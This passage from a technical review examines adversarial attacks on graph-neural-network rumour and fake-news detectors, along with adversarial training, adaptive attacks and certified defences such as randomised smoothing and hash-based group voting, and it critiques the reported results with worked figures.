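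The table gives their results on Citeseer. The attacker prepared LR-BCD separately for each model and could change a number of links equal to at most 25% of the targeted nodes' total. GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give content at each distance from a node, including the node's own content.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% |
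| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| SoftMedian | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% |

Switching from a GCN to GPRGNN adds 5.5 points under attack, and adversarial training adds 10.9 points to a GCN. Doing both adds 24.8 points. A GCN averages in a fixed way, so training can do little about it, whereas GPRGNN can learn to rely less on whatever the attacker corrupts.

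That flexibility can lead a model to ignore the graph. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network without the limit per node, it learned to ignore the links almost completely, which made it very resistant to changed links. Rumour detectors could fail in the same way. If the training attack added 50 replies to every ten-post tree, the best response might be to ignore the replies and judge only the source post. A budget that grows with the size of the tree would make this less likely.

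Memorisation is mostly not a problem with propagation trees, because the test trees come from different conversations than the training trees and the model has no clean copy to store.

### A generator that writes and places replies

Song, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, built a generator that learns both what to reply and where to post it. In one example conversation, the probability the detector assigns to "rumour" ranges from 30% to 70% depending on where the adversarial reply is posted.

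The detector turns every post into a vector with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It then estimates the importance of each link, applies a two-layer GCN and takes the mean of the node vectors. The generator is another transformer, which reads the source post and some of the replies and writes a new reply.

To train the generator, the program has to trace the detector's loss back to the generator's parameters. Picking the most likely word prevents this, because a small change in the parameters usually doesn't change which word is most likely. Song and colleagues therefore pass the detector the vector from which the generator would have picked the word. They handle the new reply's position similarly, attaching the reply to every existing post at once during training, with weights that add up to 1. The generator learns to put more weight on the posts where the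 attack works best.

Training has three stages:

1. The detector learns to label conversations, while the generator learns to write the next real reply in a conversation.
2. The detector stays fixed, and the generator learns to make it give the wrong label. It also keeps training to write like real users, so that its replies don't stand out.
3. The generator stays fixed, and the detector trains on the attacked conversations with their correct labels.

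The attack adds a single reply to each conversation and works on both rumours and non-rumours. The table shows the detector's accuracy before and after the third stage.

| Dataset | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5% | 71.1% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 59.8% | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| Pheme | 84.8% | 74.9% | 83.9% | 82.5% |

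One reply did this much damage partly because the conversations are short. Song and colleagues had to collect the reply texts themselves and dropped posts whose text was no longer available, so their Twitter15 trees average 28 posts. The average tree has about 50 replies in the version of Twitter15 that Cui and Jia used.

The published success rates of 29%, 40% and 25% overstate the attack's strength. Each rate is 100% minus the detector's accuracy under attack, so it includes conversations that the detector mislabelled even before the attack. On Pheme, the attack flipped a net of about 12% of the correct labels, less than half the published rate.

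The recovery after training is impressive, but the pipeline ends with the third stage, so the generator never adapts to the retrained detector. An attacker with access to that detector could train a new generator against it.

The detector may also have learned a shortcut. The generator's replies are meant to produce the wrong label, so they tend to support rumours and cast doubt on true stories. One published reply to a rumour includes the words "is not a false alarm". The detector could learn to recognise the generator's style and conclude the opposite of what the reply claims. This rule would be easy to learn because every conversation in the third stage contains a generated reply. An attacker could easily exploit it by imitating the style in a reply that casts doubt on a rumour, which would push the detector towards "non-rumour". Testing the detector on generated replies that point towards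 the correct label would show whether it relies on this rule.

### Altered examples and captured attacks

GACL, one of the detectors in the rumour experiments, also trains on adversarial examples. In *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Sun, Qian and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector trained only with an ordinary classification loss quickly catches rumours with obvious features but can be weak against noise and deliberately deceptive rumours. GACL therefore adds a contrastive loss and adversarial training to the usual training on propagation trees.

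This did not protect the detector from message injection, and it was fooled more often than the other two detectors. The protection from adversarial training evidently depends on how closely the training examples resemble the later attack.

A platform could make its training examples more realistic by learning from attacks it has already caught, but it may catch only a few, from attackers with different habits. *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Structured Adversarial Learning* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2020) studies such attacks on social networks. It trains a detector against spreaders who camouflage a rumour by altering the network of users, posts and comments around it.

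Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media*, try to reconstruct the attackers' strategies from such examples using inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of searching for actions that earn a known reward, this starts from observed actions and infers the reward that would explain them. Their method assumes that an attacker in situation $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

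$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta^\top f(s,a')}}$$

where $f(s,a)$ lists features of the action, such as the popularity of the user involved, and $\theta$ holds the weights to infer. If attackers keep linking rumours to popular users, the weight on popularity rises. The method fits several sets of weights, to allow for different kinds of attacker, and then trains a program to pursue the inferred rewards. The resulting attacks go into the detector's training data.

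On a Weibo network, the reconstruction used one to three recorded attacks by each of two strong methods to produce attacks that did slightly more damage than the originals. On the smaller Pheme network, its attacks did 83% as much damage as one method's and 46% as much as the other's.

The benefit for the detector is much less clear. Without any defence, an attacker who could add five links between users and messages lowered a GCN's accuracy on Weibo by at most 0.44 percentage points. Adversarial training on the reconstructed attacks reduced the largest drop to 0.27 points. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 1,017 messages, so the improvement amounts to about two messages. Clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points, more than any of the attacks lowered it.

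The test was also transductive, the setting that Gosch and colleagues criticised. The attackers added links but wrote nothing, so the results provide little evidence about injected replies. Still, learning from captured attacks is appealing for a platform, which could apply the method to replies if it could describe them with suitable features.

### Three kinds of malicious comment

*CogniDir*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, trains a fake-news detector on malicious comments that language models write. It divides them into three kinds. Suppose a health bureau reports no new cases of a respiratory illness:

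- Fact distortion invents evidence, for instance that a hospital reported 47 new cases last week.
- Logical confusion draws a false inference, for instance that the figures must be fake because people still have to wear masks.
- Emotional manipulation uses fear, for instance by citing a friend who says the hospital is hiding deaths.

Three language models of different sizes (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B) wrote the comments. Human reviewers checked 540 of them and accepted 91% as relevant, natural and consistent with their intended type.

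The detector uses the language model BERT to turn the news item and each comment into vectors. An attention layer lets these vectors influence each other, and a classifier then predicts "real" or "fake". The detector is not a GNN and doesn't use who replied to whom, so the attacker doesn't need to choose which post to reply to.

After each pass through the training data, the program tests the detector on each kind of comment and computes a vulnerability score:

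$$s_j = -a_j \ln q_j - (1-a_j)\ln(1-q_j), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j + 1}{\sum_k (s_k + 1)}$$

Here $a_j$ is the accuracy on news items with comments of kind $j$, and $q_j$ is the geometric mean of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. The share $p_j$ determines how many of the six malicious comments per news item are of kind $j$ in the next pass, so training concentrates on the kind with the highest score.

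The main results are F1 scores, which combine the detector's precision and recall and are averages over the two classes.

| Dataset | Original comments | Attacked, before robust training | Attacked, after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

Before robust training, emotional manipulation was the most effective kind of attack and fact distortion was the least effective. During training, validation accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.82 on emotional manipulation and from 0.82 to 0.90 on fact distortion, so the gap shrank from 0.23 to 0.08.

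The paper also reports that the mean attack success rate fell by 45%, to 0.116. Part of the remaining 0.116 may be ordinary error, because the reported success rate is 0.145 even when the attacker adds no comments. By the paper's own definition, it should then be zero.

The adaptive shares probably do not explain the gains. The table below uses the three accuracies from the start of training and made-up but plausible values for $q$.

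| Kind of comment | $a$ | $q$ | Score | Share | Comments out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 30.8% | 1.85 |
| Logical confusion | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 34.0% | 2.04 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 35.2% | 2.11 |

Adding 1 to each score makes the shares almost equal, so the paper's rule for rounding to whole comments gives each kind two, as it would with no scores. Yet F1 on Weibo16 fell from 0.945 to 0.821 when random scores replaced the original ones. Moderate random scores would also usually round to two of each kind, so something else probably differed between the runs. Testing a version with fixed equal shares would help show whether the scores caused the drop.

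The score can also be misleading. It is 0.33 when accuracy and $q$ are both 0.9, but also when both are 0.1 and the detector gets nearly everything wrong. This does no harm while accuracy stays above one half, as it did here, but against a stronger attack the program could neglect the most damaging kind of comment.

The choice of comment writers also affects the results. When Qwen-32B wrote all the malicious comments for both training and testing, F1 on RumourEval-19 after robust training was 0.924, compared with 0.822 for the original comments. An attack shouldn't make news easier to classify, and the paper acknowledges that the detector may have learned to recognise Qwen's style. With three writers, F1 was 0.812. But the same three writers supplied both the training and test comments, and the paper doesn't exhaustively test unseen models or prompts. Mixing writers also doesn't remove the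 shortcut available to Song and colleagues' detector, since a comment written to mislead still points away from the correct label.

### Known attacks and unknown ones

Influence-balanced training requires less knowledge of the attack than these methods do. It assumes only that attackers exploit the nodes its ranking identifies, and it needs no examples of injected text. Adversarial training needs either a program that can carry out the attack or a collection of past attacks.

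| Training | What it needs to know | Main extra work | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-balanced | Which nodes are influential | Two masked copies of each tree | One message injection attack |
| Gosch and colleagues | The attacker's budget | 20 attack steps per update | The training attack and a close relative |
| Song and colleagues | How to generate harmful replies | Training a generator | The generator used in training |
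| Lyu and colleagues | Examples of past attacks | Inferring rewards and training an attacker | Three ways of adding links |
| *CogniDir* | Three kinds of malicious comment | Writing comments and testing each kind after every pass | The same kinds, by the same writers |

Training on injected content can take much more computation than influence-balanced training. An attack of 20 gradient steps, followed by the update itself, processes the graph about 21 times, compared with three times for influence-balanced training. Gosch and colleagues kept the computation manageable by considering only a random selection of possible links at each step. On a citation network of 169,000 papers, one pass took about 10 seconds and used less than 20 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that the earlier method would have needed several terabytes. Writing comments in advance, as in *CogniDir*, also saves time,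 but the comments then can't adapt to the detector as it improves.

There is little evidence on whether training against one attack protects against others. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against LR-BCD and then attacked it with PR-BCD, which has no limit per node. It scored 60.9% on Citeseer, compared with 64.3% for a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD and 38.0% for an ordinary GCN. Most of the protection carried over, but the two attacks are nearly the same apart from their limits. GACL's failure against injected replies suggests that protection may not carry over to attacks that differ more. For malicious comments, an easy test would be to train on two of the three kinds and attack with the third.

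Influence-balanced training might transfer better because it doesn't depend on any particular wording, but neither approach has yet been shown to work against unfamiliar ways of injecting replies.

The two approaches may work best together, as SIWCon and adversarial training did on text. The closest equivalent on graphs is GACL with influence-balanced training, which resisted injected replies far better than GACL alone. *Rumor Detection with Adaptive Data Augmentation and Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) also combines altered copies of the training data with adversarial training, but not to balance influence.

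No published study seems to train the same graph-based rumour detector with balanced influence, with injected replies and with both, and compare the results. Luo and colleagues' attack could generate the replies for training, and the test replies could be generated with a different language model and placed by a different rule. The test should also include harmless machine-written replies under non-rumours. The attack targets only rumours, so a detector trained on it could learn to treat machine-written replies as a sign of a rumour.

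## Stronger attacks and provable limits

Many defences look strong because they were tested against an attack designed without them in mind. Such a test shows only that the defence stops that attack. If one attack fools 10% of trees, the best possible attack fools at least 10%, so any attack gives an upper limit on robustness. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

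### Attacks designed for the defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, measured how much testing with a fixed attack overstates robustness. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences by how they work and picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind. The seven include GNNGuard, a version of SoftMedian, GRAND and the Jaccard filter. They also tuned each defence to be more robust at the same clean accuracy, so poor tuning doesn't explain the results.

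Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each defence against attacks prepared on an ordinary GCN and against adaptive attacks, which used full knowledge of the defended model. The attacker could add and remove links in Cora ML and Citeseer. They plotted accuracy under the strongest attack they found at each budget and used the area under the curve as their measure of robustness. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, because below that level a defender would do better to use that network instead.

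Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. The worst was SVD-GCN, whose accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed only 2% of the links.

SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns. This filters out most of the links that an ordinary attack adds, and it also makes the gradients too unstable to guide a search for harmful links. During the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a weight for each new link, which estimates how well the link fits the patterns that the approximation keeps. They then tested the links they found on the unmodified defence. They took about three days to develop a first working version of this attack, compared with half an hour for the attack on the Jaccard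 filter.

Of the seven defenses, GRAND is the closest to influence-balanced training because it also hides content during training. It kept some of its advantage over a GCN, more on Citeseer than on Cora ML, but less than its designers had reported. This result is mildly encouraging for masked training. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues studied changed links in node classification, so their 40% figure doesn't estimate how much an adaptive attacker would gain by injecting replies.

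### A common test for injected nodes

Results from different papers are hard to compare when each sets its own attack budget and data split. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) standardizes both for node injection. The attacker can see the graph, but not the test nodes' labels or the target model's design. It may add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links and with features within a set range. It may also query the model a limited number of times.

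The benchmark keeps the test nodes out of the training graph, so a defender can't memorise them, which was possible in the KDD-CUP 2020 competition. It tests each of five injection attacks, including TDGIA, against several defences. Public leaderboards list the results, and anyone can check the trained models and attacked graphs.

One of its findings, relevant to rumour detectors, is that layer normalisation can make a GNN much more robust if used properly. Layer normalisation rescales each node's vector to a standard size, which limits extreme vectors without ranking nodes by influence.

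The benchmark's main omission is the adaptive attack. Neither attacker nor defender knows which method the other uses, and Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the benchmark covers only attacks prepared on another model. Zheng and colleagues accept that a defence can't be expected to stay completely secret, so they test many combinations of attacks and defences. A defence can do well in these tests by withstanding a range of known attacks and still fail against someone who studies it. The injection scenario also limits features rather than text and targets individual nodes, so it provides little evidence about replies that someone has to write or about labels for whole conversations.

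### Tests that influence balancing still needs

The published test of influence-balanced training is narrower than the benchmark. It uses one attack, one placement rule and text from a 2023 language model.

Placement is easy to vary. In a typical Weibo tree, the degree-based rule would send every message to the source post, but an attacker could instead spread the messages over many nodes. Suppose a source post has eight replies and the attacker adds eight more. Under symmetric normalisation and a mean readout, the injected replies hold these shares of the total weight:

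| Where the eight injected replies go | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| All under the source post | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| One under each existing reply | 44.3% | 41.0% |

Spreading the messages is a stronger attack with one layer and a weaker one with two, so neither placement can be assumed to be the worst case. A test should include both, as well as random placement and placement in the middle of the ranking, which the masks never touch. It should also count a tree as misclassified if any of these attacks changes its predicted label. If two placements each cause errors on a different 10 of 100 correctly classified rumours, accuracy is 90% against each placement alone and 80% against an attacker who can try both.

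Tree size and attack budget should be tested together. Reporting accuracy separately for each tree size, at budgets of 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tree's posts, would keep high accuracy on large trees from obscuring failures on small ones. A detector that reads only the source post could serve as the baseline, because injected replies can't affect it. Mujkanovic and colleagues similarly use a network that ignores links as their baseline. If a GNN's accuracy under attack falls below the baseline's, the GNN is not worth using at that budget.

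The most important missing test is an attack on the trained detector. Influence balancing should be easier to attack this way than SVD-GCN because its finished detector has no filter, so an attacker who has the parameters can follow the gradients directly. The attacker's difficulty is turning a harmful vector into words.

Brute force avoids that problem. The attacker writes a pool of, say, 20 replies, tries each one under every post, keeps the best and repeats. The first message takes 200 predictions in a ten-post tree and 16,320 in an average Weibo tree, so the attacker might try only a sample of the posts. The attack should try to narrow the gap between the scores for "rumour" and "non-rumour". Researchers should run it separately against detectors trained ordinarily, with random masks and with influence-based masks, because replies optimised against one of them would be a fixed attack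 on the other two.

The text should also vary. Current language models may write replies that are more persuasive or harder to tell from genuine ones, and comments copied from real conversations would show whether the detector has only learned to discount machine-written text. Attacks that rely on a surrogate can adopt a precaution from Lyu and colleagues, whose attacker learns from the labels of some test nodes and attacks only others. Here, that means training the surrogate on one set of conversations and attacking another.

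Passing all of these tests would make a claim of robustness much stronger, but a cleverer attack could still appear later.

### Random deletion and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing can rule out every attack within a budget, known or unknown. It makes many random variations of an input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. *EvA* (2025) explains that the result changes only slowly as the input changes, whichever model is used.

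*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to node classification. The method creates variations of the graph by deleting each link with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$. An injected node can affect a target only if a path between them survives, so the deletions limit how often it can do so, regardless of its content.

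Let $q = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. A path of $i$ links survives with probability $q^i$. If there are $n_i$ such paths from injected nodes to the target, then the probability that at least one path survives is no more than

$$\bar{p} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - q^i\right)^{n_i}$$

for a GNN with $k$ layers. The proof assumes the worst, that any message from an injected node changes the vote. The attacker can then take at most a share $\bar{p}$ of the votes from the leading class and give it to the runner-up. The label is safe if

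$$\bar{p} < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classes' shares of the vote without an attack.

Suppose $p_e$ is 0.9 and $p_n$ is 0.8, so $q$ is 0.02. A target gets 70% of votes for its leading class and 20% for the runner-up, so half the margin is 0.25. If the attacker attaches 14 nodes directly to the target and gives them no other links, $\bar{p}$ is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or 0.246, and the label is safe. With 15 nodes, $\bar{p}$ is 0.261 and the guarantee no longer holds, although the attack may still fail.

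These deletions also block genuine messages. With the same settings, a node with four neighbours receives no messages from them in 92% of the variations. The guarantee is strong largely because the classifier barely uses the graph. Lai and colleagues discard settings with lower clean accuracy than a network without links, but this doesn't show how much of the graph's benefit remains.

### One budget for many targets

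Certifying one node at a time is pessimistic when the attacker wants to change many labels, because it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget on each target separately. A collective certificate assumes that the attacker can submit only one altered graph, in which a link used against one target is mostly ineffective against the others.

Lai and colleagues calculate the largest number of targets that one attacker could endanger, then certify the rest. The exact calculation is too slow, so they let the attacker use fractions of links and endanger fractions of targets. This can only exaggerate the attacker's power, so the certificate remains valid. The table gives the share of targets certified on Citeseer, with the deletion rates used above and up to four links per injected node.

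| Injected nodes | One target at a time | Collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

A rough count explains the last row. Even if the vote on a target is unanimous, 35 direct links from injected nodes are enough to break its guarantee. An attacker with 140 nodes can do this to any one target, but has only 560 links in total, enough for 16 targets. That would leave 84 of 100 certified, and indirect paths account for at least some of the remaining difference. With 20 nodes, the attacker can't put 35 links on any target, yet the collective method certifies only 97% because it counts fractions of targets as lost. Using both methods together avoids this weakness.

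These percentages are shares of the 100 target nodes in each run, all of which the model had already classified correctly, so they aren't accuracies. If clean accuracy were 70%, a certified ratio of 81.2% would mean that about 57% of all test nodes were both correct and certified. The guarantee is based on 100,000 random samples and holds with a set level of confidence rather than with certainty. The 140 nodes make up 6.6% of the graph, although the abstract says 5%.

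Neither certificate carries over easily to conversations. A collective certificate gains its advantage from links that the attacker must divide among the targets, and separate propagation trees share no links. If the attacker has 50 replies for each tree, attacking one tree leaves no fewer replies for the others.

The readout in a graph classifier also passes an injected reply into the graph vector even if every link around it disappears, so only deleting the reply itself can block it. If the program deletes each message with probability 0.9, at least one of 50 injected replies survives in 99.5% of the variations. By the same kind of bound, even a unanimous vote would be safe against only six replies. If the program deleted 99% of messages, at least one of the 50 would survive in 39.5% of the variations, which a vote of about 90% to 10% could withstand. But an average Weibo tree would then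 have about eight posts left in each variation, and a ten-post tree would usually have none.

### Splitting a graph into voting groups

Another way to limit each node is to let it take part in only one vote. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, do this for node classification and for whole graphs. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an identifier into a seemingly random number, assigns every node to one of $T$ groups.
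2. The classifier labels each group's part of the graph separately, and each label counts as one vote.
3. The label with the most votes wins, and the margin determines how many nodes an attacker would have to add.

An injected node belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote, however many links it has. Li and Wang also describe a version that assigns links to groups instead, so a node with three links can change up to three votes. The two limits are the same for a reply in a propagation tree, since each reply adds exactly one link.

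Changing one vote narrows the margin by two. The label is therefore safe against $m$ injected nodes if

$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the votes for the leading class and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 30 groups vote 22 to 8 for "rumour". Seven injected replies can at most produce a tie at 15 to 15, so the label is safe against seven if ties go to "rumour" and against six if they don't. This guarantee is certain, because the method uses no random sampling. It holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

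Withstanding 50 injected replies requires a margin of at least 100 votes, such as 200 to 100 among 300 groups. More groups allow larger margins, but each group then contains less evidence. An average Weibo tree split into 300 groups has fewer than three posts per group.

Li and Wang measured the cost in clean accuracy on four collections of graphs, each with two classes:

| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | Ordinary GCN | Groups of nodes | Groups of links |
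|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 15.7 | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| MUTAG | 30.3 | 71% | 65% | 66% |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| DD | 284.3 | 80% | 81% | 79% |

The loss ranges from zero to six points. Both versions certify about 60% of graphs as correct when the attacker can make 10 changes, and the largest budget they can withstand on these collections is about 25 changes. The 60% needs a baseline, though, because a classifier that always gave the same label would be certified at any budget, and its certified accuracy would equal that label's share of the data.

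Li and Wang's method, which classifies with groups of nodes, took 15 to 36 times as long as an ordinary GCN but much less time than random deletion. On the PubMed citation network, it took 43 seconds, while an earlier smoothing method for injected nodes, on which Lai and colleagues built theirs, took nearly 17 hours. Li and Wang's method also certified more nodes against injection when each new node could add five links.

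Adapting the method to rumour detection would require hashing an identifier that never changes, such as a message's permanent number. If the hash used the message's position in the conversation instead, one early injected reply could shift all the later ones into different groups and void the proof. The order of nodes can also matter in ordinary use. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025), which certifies a related voting scheme against changed links, notes that performance may vary with node order.

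Splitting would also put the source post in only one group, which would probably hurt detectors that rely on it. Since the attacker can't edit that post, a designer could copy it into every group. Each injected reply would still affect only one group's vote, as long as the detector computed vectors separately for each group. The guarantee would then cover added replies but not changes to the source post. This variant would need its own test of clean accuracy.

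Small trees remain a problem. With ten posts and 300 groups, at least 290 groups are empty. If empty groups vote, their default label decides the result whatever the posts contain. If they abstain, the genuine posts account for at most ten votes, while the attacker's 50 replies may add as many as 50 more. No choice of groups gives a useful guarantee when the attacker can supply most of the evidence.

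Training data can get similar protection. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, split every training graph into parts, train a separate classifier on each set of parts and let the classifiers vote. An injected link then affects only one classifier. This would matter to a platform that retrains on recent conversations, but the number of changes the guarantee tolerates is a total for the whole training set. An attacker who adds one reply to each of several hundred conversations could reach every classifier. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also builds on splitting and voting, but covers flipped labels and changed links rather than new nodes.

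The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes that certified approaches so far handle only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

### A proven cap and a trained tendency

Influence-balanced training and group voting both aim to stop a few nodes from deciding a label. The training only encourages even influence and does not guarantee it for new trees or injected messages. Group voting caps the influence of every node, including nodes added later.

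The cap is looser than the limit that exactly equal weights would give. In an average Weibo tree with 300 groups, 50 injected replies can change at most 50 votes, or 17% of the total. With equal weights, their share would be under 6%. But no one has shown that a trained detector can reach equal weights, whereas the 17% cap holds for any detector and any text.

The cap also doesn't require influence to be evenly spread. One reply may decide its group's vote while the others in the group make no difference, but this does little harm because the reply still controls only one vote. A limit on the largest possible effect is enough for a guarantee against a few injected messages, regardless of the gap between high- and low-influence nodes.

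The two methods could also work together. A detector that stays accurate when messages are missing should classify small groups more accurately, which would widen the voting margins and so strengthen the certificate. However, the current masks hide a tenth of a tree, while a group in a 300-way split is missing more than 99% of it. Li and Wang train their classifiers on the groups themselves and found that this improves certified accuracy, especially on large datasets. Masked training would probably have to hide far more of each tree to have a similar effect.
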